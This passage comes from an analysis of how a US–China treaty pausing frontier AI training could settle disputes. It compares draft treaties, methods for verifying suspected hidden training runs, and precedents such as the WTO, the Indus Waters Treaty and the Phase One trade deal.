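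Withdrawing would not let A resume training either. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In that time, the departing state must either move its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips abroad, to a place under Council-approved control, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, it remains subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

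One advantage of this is that a government tired of the pause could not escape it by making a weak accusation. However, a government that sincerely believed its rival was pulling ahead could lawfully sabotage or bomb the rival's chips, but would break the agreement by switching its own chips back on for training. It might claim that the rival's material breach had released it under general treaty law, and the rival would deny the breach. Negotiators who wanted a truly reciprocal pause would have to add a clause on when one side's violation frees the other, which this draft lacks.

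### A central agency instead of a two-member council

The draft revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The earlier text has the same deadlines (36 hours, 5 days and 24 hours), limit of 20 inspections and penalties, and differs mainly in who decides.

The earlier treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors and an Executive Council of 15. Five seats would always go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten would have two-year terms. Each member would have one vote and none would have a veto. A majority could approve a challenge inspection or find that a state had broken the treaty.

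In the data centre case, A would need eight of the fifteen votes for an inspection. Some members might vote with their allies whatever the evidence, but B, with only one vote, could no longer end the case alone. B could still obstruct the inspection, because the inspected state must approve the inspectors. This would matter little if the agency had settled its lists of inspectors in advance. But the text does not rule out B striking off names after a request, which could delay the inspection indefinitely.

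The larger council could also judge A. It would review any Protective Action and report to a conference of all the parties, and A could lose the vote. This procedure could at least produce a result, though a great power might not accept it.

Under the earlier treaty, A would have less evidence of its own, because the agency would keep what it learned about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. It would then give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. The revised draft gives the US and Chinese governments all of the agency's information from the start. That makes sense if neither government would trust checks it did not control, but it does not explain why the revision also replaced the majority vote on inspections. The two governments could have shared the evidence and still left the decision to a larger council.

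### The 2023 draft for a global compute cap

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, set the same basic limit of 10^24 FLOP but left disputes almost entirely to the governments involved. Under Article XII, they would "consult together" and settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, in line with Article 33 of the UN Charter. These means include mediation, arbitration and the courts, but A and B would have to agree on one.

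Under Miotti's treaty, the parties would promise to negotiate later over an agency to verify compliance and over rules for independent investigations. Until then, one state's leaders could raise a suspected breach on an international hotline and the accused state's leaders could deny it. The treaty has no council, no deadlines for answering a complaint and no list of penalties. States would also report to the UN Security Council an "individual or group" they suspect of working on highly dangerous AI, a phrase that fits a rogue company better than a rival government.

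A could still lawfully resume training by withdrawing from the agreement. It would have to give six months' notice and name the extraordinary events behind its decision, but it would not have to surrender its chips. The US–Soviet commission gave governments a regular place to argue before any withdrawal. Miotti's draft provides for a conference of all parties at least once a year, which would be a slow and very public setting for a complaint about a suspected training run.

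### Other proposals

Few other proposals seem to include a dispute procedure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and examined five processes that an agreement would need (building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification and incentives), but did not include settling disputes. Their proposed treaty would give a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would judge whether a model was too dangerous, not whether a government had lied about its training runs.

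Research from 2026 has a similar emphasis. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals and deliberately excludes proposals about institutional design. *The Closing Window* (2026) bases its plan on the draft by Scher and colleagues. It keeps the draft's training limit, chip monitoring, chip production tracking, research restrictions and international checks, but its list of key elements doesn't include a dispute procedure.

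No other 2026 draft is known to contain a full dispute clause, though a less widely read proposal may have one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and dependent on monitoring technology that is not yet good enough. That may be why so many researchers have worked on detection first. A council can't rule on a training run that nobody can detect, but better detection would not have helped State A once State B had voted against the inspection.

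## What could inspectors establish about a suspected training run?

Suppose State B lets inspectors into the data centre where State A suspects secret training, but says the site only serves existing models to users. To test that claim, the inspectors need to know how many chips the site holds, whether the chips are training or serving models, how much computation they have done, and since when.

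No inspector is known to have checked such facts in a dispute between governments. Researchers' claims about the methods are based on engineering judgement, simulations and small experiments.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could start by walking through the halls, counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with B's declaration and the manufacturer's delivery records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded that such visits could begin immediately, with cameras later confirming that the declared chips stay in place. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise rates data centre inspections high for readiness, but rates hardware that tracks a chip's location low. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests requiring a unique identifier on every AI chip, which would make the comparison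 easier.

Inspectors would only need to read the numbers on a random sample of chips. If one chip in twenty failed to match the declaration, a sample of 60 would include at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. Inspecting one site would probably take a day or two.

The count shows only what the site could have done. At half their peak speed, 100 H100s would take about 230 days to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, while 10,000 would take just over two days. A low count could therefore clear B of a recent oversized run at that site, but a high count would not reduce A's suspicion.

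### Training or serving?

Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, which gives the chips' power use a fairly regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to search for that rhythm in the power use of a whole site, but the tests used simulated data because real measurements were not available. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power monitoring is ready for spotting large clusters of chips. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

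Sensors closer to the chips can reveal more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. A program trained on recordings of permitted work, in this case idling and serving a model, flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

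That result is impressive for one chip running a small model, but monitoring a real data centre would be much harder. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. Two earlier studies that he describes used programs that learned from labelled examples of AI training and other work. The programs were 97% and 98% accurate, but did worse against some disguises that were not among those examples.

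Kimpson's method also needs trustworthy recordings of permitted work from the suspected chips. The program raised constant false alarms when the recordings were incomplete, and it could miss training without any sign of a fault if they were corrupted. Inspectors would have to make the recordings when the pause began, because A would have little reason to trust recordings made at B's site after the accusation.

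The two states could also make large training runs impractical at sites meant for serving models. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas users' questions and the model's answers are small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. If B had accepted this at the start, inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing B's code.

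### How much computation, and since when?

Researchers propose measuring past computation with a method called compute accounting. B keeps a log of what its chips have done, and inspectors check samples of it, partly by rerunning the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspectors then assess whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a forbidden run.

Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At half the peak speed of an H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours, just under 8% of that total. B therefore has to account for more than 92% of the site's chip-hours before A can rule out such a run. The draft's lower limit is 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, and A can rule that out only if B accounts for more than 99%.

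Such precision would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the margin of error small could require a sensor or network monitor for every chip, which would mean millions of new devices. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact. With an error of several per cent, an honest B could still show that it had stayed within the higher limit, but not that it had stayed within the lower one.

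Inspectors can re-run B's work only if B has kept the necessary records from the beginning. For a model that serves users, these include the users' prompts and the random numbers used to produce the answers. Baker and colleagues calculate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, so privacy is the bigger obstacle. One safeguard they suggest is keeping the data only briefly, perhaps for days. A commission would need the data kept longer, or it might be gone before A complained.

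Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as the weakest option against an adversary. The paper cites an estimate that secure on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

It is difficult to establish afterwards when training began, because newly installed sensors cannot record earlier activity. Inspectors would have to rely on delivery notes, electricity bills and the operator's billing records. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But B or a company under its authority would have written many of these records, so comparing them with foreign suppliers' records would help.

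Interviews with staff could fill some of the gaps. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many of the people who built and ran the data centres. Inspectors could ask engineers, electricians and managers separately when the work changed. Interviews need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team.

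Whistleblowers need a safe way to speak before anyone makes a complaint. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit an office the inspectors control, and that every visit last the same amount of time so that B cannot tell who reported something. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes adding financial rewards and asylum for the whistleblower's family. He cites the US financial regulator's programme, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

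The times in the table are rough estimates for inspectors who have just entered B's site.

| Question | Main evidence | Readiness | With monitoring already in place | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | Declarations, serial numbers, a physical count | Usable now | Hours | A day or two |
| Are they training or serving? | Power sensors, network limits, workload logs | Experiments and simulations | Hours | Weeks, and only for current work |
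| How much computation have they done? | Logs, sensor records, re-running samples | Needs years of development | Days to weeks | Perhaps never |
| Since when? | Delivery, billing and power records, interviews | Usable now, but open to dispute | Days | Weeks |

A commission could rule quickly only if monitoring was in place before the complaint. Inspectors could then compare B's explanation with existing sensor readings and logs. Without that monitoring, they could count chips, collect paperwork and interview people, but would have trouble proving how much computation took place.

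*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access can often replace missing technology, though it accepts that most methods need years of research. If B opened its code and let inspectors stay at the site, the inspectors could learn a great deal about its current work within days. But they would still depend on B's own records to learn what it did in the previous month, and few governments would give a rival that much access.

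### What one inspection leaves out

If inspectors found no breach at one data centre, they still could not rule out a training run elsewhere in the country. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is trying to hide them, but are much less reliable for smaller ones. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Many of the rest probably have ordinary owners too, but around a million could remain unaccounted for.

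The inspectors should therefore limit their finding to what they checked. They might be able to support a finding that no run above 10^24 FLOP has taken place at this site since 1 March, but not that B is complying. If A's real fear is a secret site, a separate inquiry would have to draw on chip sales, intelligence and whistleblowers, and no one can say in advance how long that would take.

### When A will not reveal its source

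A may have learned about the training from an intercepted call or an agent inside B's company. As in the US–Soviet argument about missile telemetry, A could lose the source by explaining its complaint, but B can dismiss a complaint that A will not explain.

A joint commission could let secret intelligence trigger an inspection without counting it as proof. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in which the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, so the case shows how a tip can lead to a request for inspection, but not how inspectors can determine whether a breach occurred. Baker and colleagues add that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

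Under this rule, A could tell the inspectors which building to visit and what to look for, but they could base their finding only on evidence they had gathered themselves and could show to both governments. A might know it was right and still lose the case. That is a drawback, but without the rule a government could end the pause with evidence that nobody else could examine.

A yearly quota of routine short-notice inspections would protect A's source better, because A could use one to visit the suspected site without giving a reason.

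### When B has secrets to protect

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the files that store its parameters, has the model. B could also be running military work on the same chips. It therefore has legitimate reasons to restrict inspectors, as the owner of a chemical plant does. Covering the machines would do little to protect B's secrets, because the valuable ones are in the data. Counting chips and reading power meters reveal far less than reading code.

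Managed access to a data centre could begin with these outside checks. If they were not enough, a program could compare B's logs with the sensor data and report only whether they matched. Baker and colleagues point out that a single yes or no reveals almost nothing. A report of a few thousand characters might reveal a valuable algorithm but would be far too short to contain a large model. B's own employees could then examine the records under supervision, and A's inspectors would read the code only as a last resort.

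Both sides would have to trust the computer that ran the comparison, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid part of this problem by monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. The monitoring would store digital fingerprints of the traffic, which are short codes calculated from the data. If B later handed over a log of its traffic, inspectors could check it against the fingerprints without having kept copies of the traffic. The monitoring also has to be running before the complaint is made.

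If B refused to explain some chip time because it was used for military work, the inspectors could count that time as available for training. In the example above, B could keep 5% of the site's chip-hours secret for one month without having enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP, but after two months it would have enough. B would do better to put its military computing in a separate declared site, with checks that both governments had agreed on before the pause.

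### How much proof is enough?

Suppose a test detects hidden training nine times out of ten and gives a false alarm in one honest case out of twenty. If the inspectors initially think there is a 10% chance that B is training, an alarm raises it to about 67%. With Gan's payoffs, A should resume only if it is at least about 79% sure, so one alarm would not be enough. A second alarm from an equally good and independent test would raise the probability to about 97%.

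The starting estimate matters as much as the test. A government that already put the chance of cheating at 50% would be about 95% sure after the first alarm. A and B could therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about how likely cheating was.

A fixed standard of proof would reduce this problem. The commission could require two independent kinds of evidence before it treated an allegation as true, such as sensor readings and consistent statements from several employees. Two sensors that relied on the same corrupted recordings would count as one. Baker and colleagues similarly favour largely independent methods, so that a weakness in one does not disable the others.

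Even with such a standard, some inquiries would end without an answer. When the IAEA gets an odd result at a nuclear site, it first asks the government for clarification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). It may then request more information, ask for access beyond what it normally has, or repeat its measurements, sometimes with part of the plant shut down.

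### Three possible findings

Baker and colleagues also list responses to ambiguous evidence, but they do not give a scale for reporting how strong the evidence is. The commission could adopt a scale with three possible findings. Each would cover only the facts, leaving the question of a breach for a separate decision.

| Finding | What the evidence must show | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Two independent kinds of evidence show the activity that A alleged | B stops the activity and preserves its records, and the commission considers whether it was a breach and how A may respond |
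| Unresolved | The evidence fits both accounts, or the inspectors could not see enough | A may not resume training on this ground, and B accepts closer monitoring of the site until a fixed date |
| Unfounded | The inspectors can account for enough of the site's chips and time to rule out the alleged run | The case closes, any temporary restrictions end, and A needs new evidence to reopen it |

Inspectors should call a complaint "unfounded" only if they have positive evidence that B did not breach the pause. If they found nothing in the rooms that B let them see, they would have to report the case as unresolved. A should face no penalty for an honest complaint that turned out to be wrong, or it might keep its next suspicion to itself and act on it alone.

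A guilty B might try to get an "unresolved" finding every time by answering slowly, losing records and claiming military secrecy. The inspectors should therefore state why they could not reach an answer. If B withheld logs that it had promised to keep, the commission could treat that as a separate violation. If B cooperated fully and the methods were too weak, it should not be punished. The extra monitoring would still make the next complaint about the site easier to settle.

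Under this arrangement, A would have to live with doubt. A government that thinks it could lose everything in a few weeks might refuse to, however carefully the inspectors worded their report.

### Complaints about research

An agreement might restrict research into better AI methods as well as large training runs, because better methods let a state do more with the same chips. Scher reviewed 28 ways of checking such restrictions and remained uncertain how well governments could enforce them. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are the easiest to set up. Most methods that examine what chips are doing need more development.

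Complaints about small experiments would be the hardest to resolve. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring only at 16 H100s or more, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

A would have a better chance if B tried to use the results. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips. Inspectors at a monitored data centre could then check whether B's training code contained important methods that nobody knew before the pause. Unexpectedly capable models would also be a reason to investigate but would not prove a breach, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how a change in training will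 affect a model's abilities.

Secret data centres worry Scher most, and automating AI research could make them harder to expose. At present, a hidden research project needs skilled people, any of whom might talk. He estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI, which is few enough for inspectors to concentrate on. If AI systems took over most of the research, a hidden project would still need chips but far fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

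Most complaints about small-scale research would therefore probably end as "unresolved". Negotiators could still ban such research and let the commission ask questions about it, but suspected violations would be poor grounds for resuming training.

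## Who decides when the accused state sits on the commission?

Suppose inspectors report that the chips in State B's data centre did far more computation than its users can explain. The commission then has to decide whether B broke the pause. If it has two members and needs consensus, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, B could block any ruling against itself.

Governments have used at least six rules for such decisions.

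| Decision rule | Who can block a finding | What happens without agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation with no ruling | There is no finding to block | Each government judges for itself | Standing Consultative Commission |
| Consensus including the accused | Any member, including the accused | No finding, and the complaint stays open | Most decisions of the Iran deal's Joint Commission |
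| Qualified majority | A large enough minority | The proposal fails if it falls short of the required votes | Five of eight votes on access to Iranian sites |
| A default that takes effect unless members agree to stop it | No member alone, if stopping it takes consensus | The finding or penalty takes effect | World Trade Organization rulings; snapback |
| Neutral expert or tribunal | Neither party, once the neutral is in place | The neutral decides | Indus Waters Treaty |
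| Complainant free to act after consultation | There is no finding to block | The complainant responds on its own judgement | US–China Phase One trade agreement |

A majority rule would help only if the United States and China gave votes to other countries. The last three rules in the table can work between two governments that disagree.

### The World Trade Organization's reverse consensus

The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears complaints that a member's tariffs, subsidies or regulations break its trade agreements. Under the earlier system, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, independent panels heard such complaints, but a government that lost could veto adoption of the panel's report. The European Economic Community admitted in 1988 that this might seem "illogical", according to *Arrested Norm Development*, an academic article on WTO disputes.

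In 1994, the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* reversed the consensus rule for setting up a panel, adopting its report and authorising retaliation. Ordinary decisions still need consensus, meaning that no member at the meeting formally objects. But these three steps go ahead unless there is a consensus against them, so every member, including the government that won, would have to agree to block a ruling.

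A WTO complaint begins with consultations. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases, the complainant can ask for a panel, normally of three people. Citizens of the disputing countries may not serve unless both sides agree. If they can't agree on the panellists within 20 days, either side can ask the Director-General to choose them. Countries are not supposed to link complaints and counter-complaints about separate matters, a rule that might have helped the US–Soviet commission.

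A government that loses and does not comply within a reasonable time may face retaliation. The winner can ask to suspend some of its own trade commitments, up to a level equivalent to the harm it suffered. If the loser disputes the amount, an arbitrator decides, and the winner must wait for the ruling before retaliating. Members also promise not to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules. Together, these provisions cover all four jobs a joint commission might do.

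The weak point was the Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law. It had seven seats, and three members heard each case. The reverse rule did not cover appointments, so any government could block a new member. The United States began blocking every appointment in 2017, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear an appeal.

Under WTO rules, members cannot consider a panel's report for adoption until any appeal is complete. Governments that lost before a panel could once again veto rulings against them, by appealing to a body that could not sit.

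The USTR, the US government's trade office, accused the Appellate Body of repeatedly missing its mandatory 90-day deadline, which it had generally met before 2011. Washington also accused the body of "judicial activism" that limited US freedom to regulate. Some other governments shared this concern, but the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* notes that defenders blamed scarce resources and ambiguous agreements. Whoever was right, a government that disliked the rulings could simply withhold its consent to appointments, without persuading anyone to change the rules.

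Since 2020, a group of World Trade Organization members that includes China and the European Union has used arbitration in place of appeals. The arrangement only works between members that have agreed to it, and the United States has not.

In an AI pause, the equivalent weakness would be any seat that A and B had to fill jointly. The negotiators could avoid it by having an outsider fill the seat, as the Director-General does for panels. They could also limit what an appeal suspends. A WTO appeal covers only questions of law, yet it suspends the whole report. An AI agreement could put the factual findings into effect immediately, so that B would have to stop the disputed work during an appeal over what counts as training.

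Snapback started with one government's notice, whereas the WTO's default takes effect only after an independent panel has reported. If A's accusation alone allowed A to resume training unless both sides agreed otherwise, B would have no protection even if it were innocent.

### The Indus Waters Treaty and India's suspension

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. The three western rivers go mainly to Pakistan, which lies downstream, but India may build hydroelectric plants on them if the designs stay within the treaty's limits.

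India and Pakistan each appoint one commissioner to the Permanent Indus Commission. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet*, the commission handles "questions", a neutral expert resolves "differences", and a court of arbitration set up for the case hears "disputes". The expert is an engineer, and the court's seven members include both lawyers and engineers. The World Bank, which signed the Indus Waters Treaty, helps with these appointments. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2025), the first concrete use of the procedure beyond the commission was in 2007, when an expert ruled on the design of India's Baglihar dam.

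The next big disagreement was over which procedure to use. In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court to consider the designs of two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. In October India asked for a neutral expert to consider nearly identical questions. The World Bank paused both appointments that December and resumed both in 2022. Both governments had accepted outside decisions in principle, but the disagreement over procedure left them without one for six years.

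India argued that a disagreement could become a "dispute" only after an expert had classed it as one, unless the commissioners agreed otherwise. *The Indus waters treaty* (2026), a legal analysis that an Indian embassy circulated, defends a similar reading. The court unanimously disagreed, according to *The Court of Arbitration Renders its Award on Competence* (2023), a press release from its secretariat, the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The court held that Pakistan could come to it directly because nobody had yet requested an expert. It also held that the treaty let the court, not either government, decide whether it had jurisdiction.

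India refused to appear or to appoint its two arbitrators. The other five members continued because the court considered that a party's absence did not affect its powers. The WTO's appeal stage, by contrast, had closed because of empty seats.

On 22 April 2025, attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing the attack, which Pakistan denied. The next day India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. It then asked the neutral expert to pause his work, although India itself had requested that procedure.

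The neutral expert refused India's request because it would let one party decide when the case stopped and restarted, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026). He did not rule on whether India could suspend the treaty, because both governments had told him that question was outside his competence. In November 2025 he held a five-day meeting in Vienna without India. The case was still pending in July 2026.

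On 31 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force despite the suspension, according to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026). It found that the treaty did not allow one side to suspend it and that sovereignty did not justify doing so. The court also held that supporting terrorism, even if Pakistan had done so, would not be a material breach of a treaty about water. If a tribunal for the AI pause took the same approach, a government could not suspend the pause because of a crisis over Taiwan or a new round of tariffs.

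The judges also rejected the argument that the suspension was a lawful countermeasure, a temporary breach meant to bring the other side back into compliance, partly because it would prevent the parties from resuming performance of the treaty and disable the procedures for settling disputes. This reasoning would be awkward for State A. Researchers learn things from resumed training that they can't unlearn, so A would struggle to describe the resumption as temporary.

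India's absence did not stop either body from working, but it made the facts harder to obtain. The expert had ordered India to provide an updated construction schedule for the Ratle plant by 25 April 2025, and by January 2026 it had not. Aaj TV's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that the court also continued although India did not cooperate with an order for information. Withheld information would be a bigger problem for an AI tribunal. Pakistan could argue from dam designs India had already shared, but A's case might depend entirely on logs inside B's data centre. The agreement would have to say that a tribunal may draw conclusions if B refuses to hand over the logs.

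The expert and the court also differed over pausing construction before a ruling. In early 2025 Pakistan wanted the expert to seek a promise that India would not pour concrete for part of the Ratle dam before a site visit. He decided that his powers covered the conduct of the case, not the construction, but warned India that it might have to alter finished work. In August 2026 the court ordered India not to pour concrete above specified levels in the dam wall and the power intake until 90 days after the expert's decision, which ThePrint says is due in July 2027. If negotiators want an AI tribunal to be able to stop a training run before it rules, they should state that power explicitly.

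India rejected the ruling the day it came out. Its foreign ministry said that the court had "no jurisdiction whatsoever" over India's sovereign decisions and that the suspension "remains in force" (The Indian Express, *‘No jurisdiction’: India rejects international court’s order on Indus Water Treaty*, 2026). The Pakistani analyst Ayesha Siddiqa told Krishnan (*India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, 2026) that the court could not enforce its ruling but that it gave Pakistan "a moral edge".

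Indian experts told Krishnan that India lacks the dams and canals to stop the western rivers, and that building them would take years or decades. This limits the damage for now and gives Pakistan time to collect favourable rulings. A state that quit an AI pause might already have all the chips it needed, so the other side might not have as much time.

### The US–China Phase One agreement

The closest precedent between the United States and China, the Phase One trade agreement signed in January 2020, has no judge. In it, China made commitments on matters such as intellectual property and purchases of American goods. Each side set up an office to monitor the deal and handle complaints. IELP Blog's *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020) reprints in full Article 7.4, which sets out their procedure.

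The complainant sends its "appeal" to the other government's office, so the accused state is the first to assess the charge. Officials then discuss it. If they can't resolve it, the appeal goes to a deputy US trade representative and a Chinese vice minister, and then to the US trade representative and a Chinese vice premier. The exchange is confidential unless both governments agree to share it.

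If the top officials can't resolve the complaint either, the two sides hold quick talks about a response. If those talks fail, the complainant may act on the facts provided during consultations by suspending one of its own obligations or taking another measure "in a proportionate way that it considers appropriate". The accused state can ask for one more urgent meeting before the measure takes effect.

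If the accused state thinks the complainant acted in good faith, it may not retaliate or challenge the measure. If it thinks the complainant acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the agreement. The drafters presumably wanted to prevent a repeat of the tariffs and counter-tariffs that preceded the deal.

IELP Blog, which covers international economic law, questioned what this added. The Trump administration had already shown that it would impose tariffs when it was unhappy with China's conduct. Without a neutral ruling, the blog suggested, China had little reason to react differently to tariffs under the agreement than to earlier ones.

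Later events give that doubt some support. China's State Council Information Office (2025) said in a white paper that China had "upheld the spirit of contract" despite several adverse factors. In October 2025 the US trade office opened an investigation into whether China had kept its commitments, but it did so under American trade law. Neither government is known to have suspended an obligation under Article 7.4, yet the agreement did not lead them to a shared answer on whether China had complied.

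Article 7.4 is attractive as a model for an AI pause because both governments have signed it. It would also stop B from trapping A in endless talks, since A could act after the last meeting. But it handles a false alarm badly. If A honestly but wrongly concludes that B is training and resumes its own work, B must either watch A advance or leave the pause, and with Gan's payoffs it would leave.

The phrase about facts "provided during the consultations" could also let B provide no facts and then argue that A had nothing to act on, unless the agreement treated silence as a violation in itself.

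### What general treaty law allows

If a pause treaty had no rule about responses to a breach, general treaty law would supply one. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without a legal basis or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty.

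A secret training run far above the limit would almost certainly qualify, because the purpose of the pause is to prevent such runs, but a late declaration of a few hundred chips probably would not. In the first case, A could lawfully suspend its promise not to train and resume training, even though the treaty has no provision for this.

If other countries joined the pause, the parties not in breach could suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. Any one of them could also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changed every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a pause on AI training seems to fit the same description.

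Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not specify who decides whether a breach took place. Under the convention's procedure, a state claiming a breach must notify the other state and wait three months before acting, except in cases of special urgency. If the other state objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. China has joined the convention, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it. American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but it is less clear whether the three-month procedure is customary law. India and Pakistan are not parties either, yet the Indus court still judged India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty under the general law of treaties.

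The parties can replace this default, because Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach. The pause agreement could make resumption depend on a finding by the commission, or forbid it during an investigation. If the agreement doesn't address the point, A can claim a right to resume and B can dispute it.

None of this would apply if the pause were a political pledge, because the convention covers only written agreements between states that international law governs. If two presidents announced that each "intends" to halt large training runs, with the clear understanding that neither is legally bound, there would be no treaty to breach or suspend. A could resume training without proving anything, and B could accuse it of bad faith but not of breaking the law.

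The pause's legal force depends on whether the two governments meant to bind themselves under international law, and the wording is the best evidence of that. A US president can make some binding agreements without a Senate vote, so the lack of one would not by itself make the pause a nonbinding pledge. A pledge could still have a joint commission, but either side could lawfully ignore the commission's procedures or end the pause.

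### Do states break agreements by mistake or on purpose?

The choice of rule depends partly on why governments fail to comply. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They traced most failures to ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity to do what they promised, and the time that big changes take. They thought sanctions were politically damaging and seldom worked. Their remedy, often called the management approach, is to make states' conduct more visible, clear up disagreements about what a treaty means, help governments that are struggling, and use continued discussion to press those that are not trying.

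The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply with most treaties, but suspected that this was because most treaties require little. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. States usually gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. Good compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how well states would comply with a deep one.

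The US–Soviet record contains evidence for both views. Many of the complaints of the 1970s seem to fit the Chayeses' explanation, because they arose from unclear wording or, in the case of missile launchers that were dismantled late, perhaps from limited capacity. But the stakes were often low, as Downs and his colleagues would expect, and Moscow gave way over the Krasnoyarsk radar only when the violation threatened a treaty it wanted.

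A pause on frontier training would be a very deep agreement for the two leading countries, since both would otherwise be training as fast as they could. Gan's payoffs can put rough numbers on the problem. Let q be the probability that A catches a secret run by B and responds in time. B then expects

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q

from cheating and 2.5 from complying. Cheating stops being attractive once q reaches about 32%, the figure that Gan gives. If a successful secret run were worth 4.0 to B instead of 3.2, q would have to be 50%. If it were worth 6.0, q would have to be 70%. The pause would need stronger enforcement as AI became more valuable, even if the text never changed.

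The decision rule affects q. Suppose A's sensors would catch 60% of secret runs, but in half of those cases B could use its seat on the commission to delay a response until it was too late. q would then be 30%, and B would do better by cheating.

That makes the enforcement view the better guide to a large secret run that B's government has ordered. But most complaints would probably be about something else, such as a disagreement among engineers over whether adjusting an existing model counts as training, or a company in B exceeding the limit without telling its government. In such cases the Chayeses' approach takes less effort and is less dangerous. A threat to resume training would not clarify an ambiguous definition, and it might discourage B from admitting a mistake.

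The enforcement argument is also weaker in one respect when there are only two parties. At the WTO, a winning government can withdraw a limited trade benefit while the rest of the system continues. Here, A's most obvious punishment is to resume training, which would end the cooperation it was meant to protect. The agreement would work better if it also allowed smaller penalties, such as closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of some of B's chips, or a cut in the computing power B may use for permitted work.

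The commission could therefore use different rules for different decisions. The two governments could keep settling definitions and minor errors by consensus. An inspection should go ahead unless both governments agree to cancel it. For an alleged run above the limit, a neutral panel would decide whether the run took place and whether it broke the agreement, and its finding would stand unless both governments rejected it. This would prevent the accused government from vetoing a finding against itself and its accuser from treating a suspicion as a ruling. No known agreement between the two countries works this way, so it is uncertain whether they would accept it.

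### Who could be the neutral third member?

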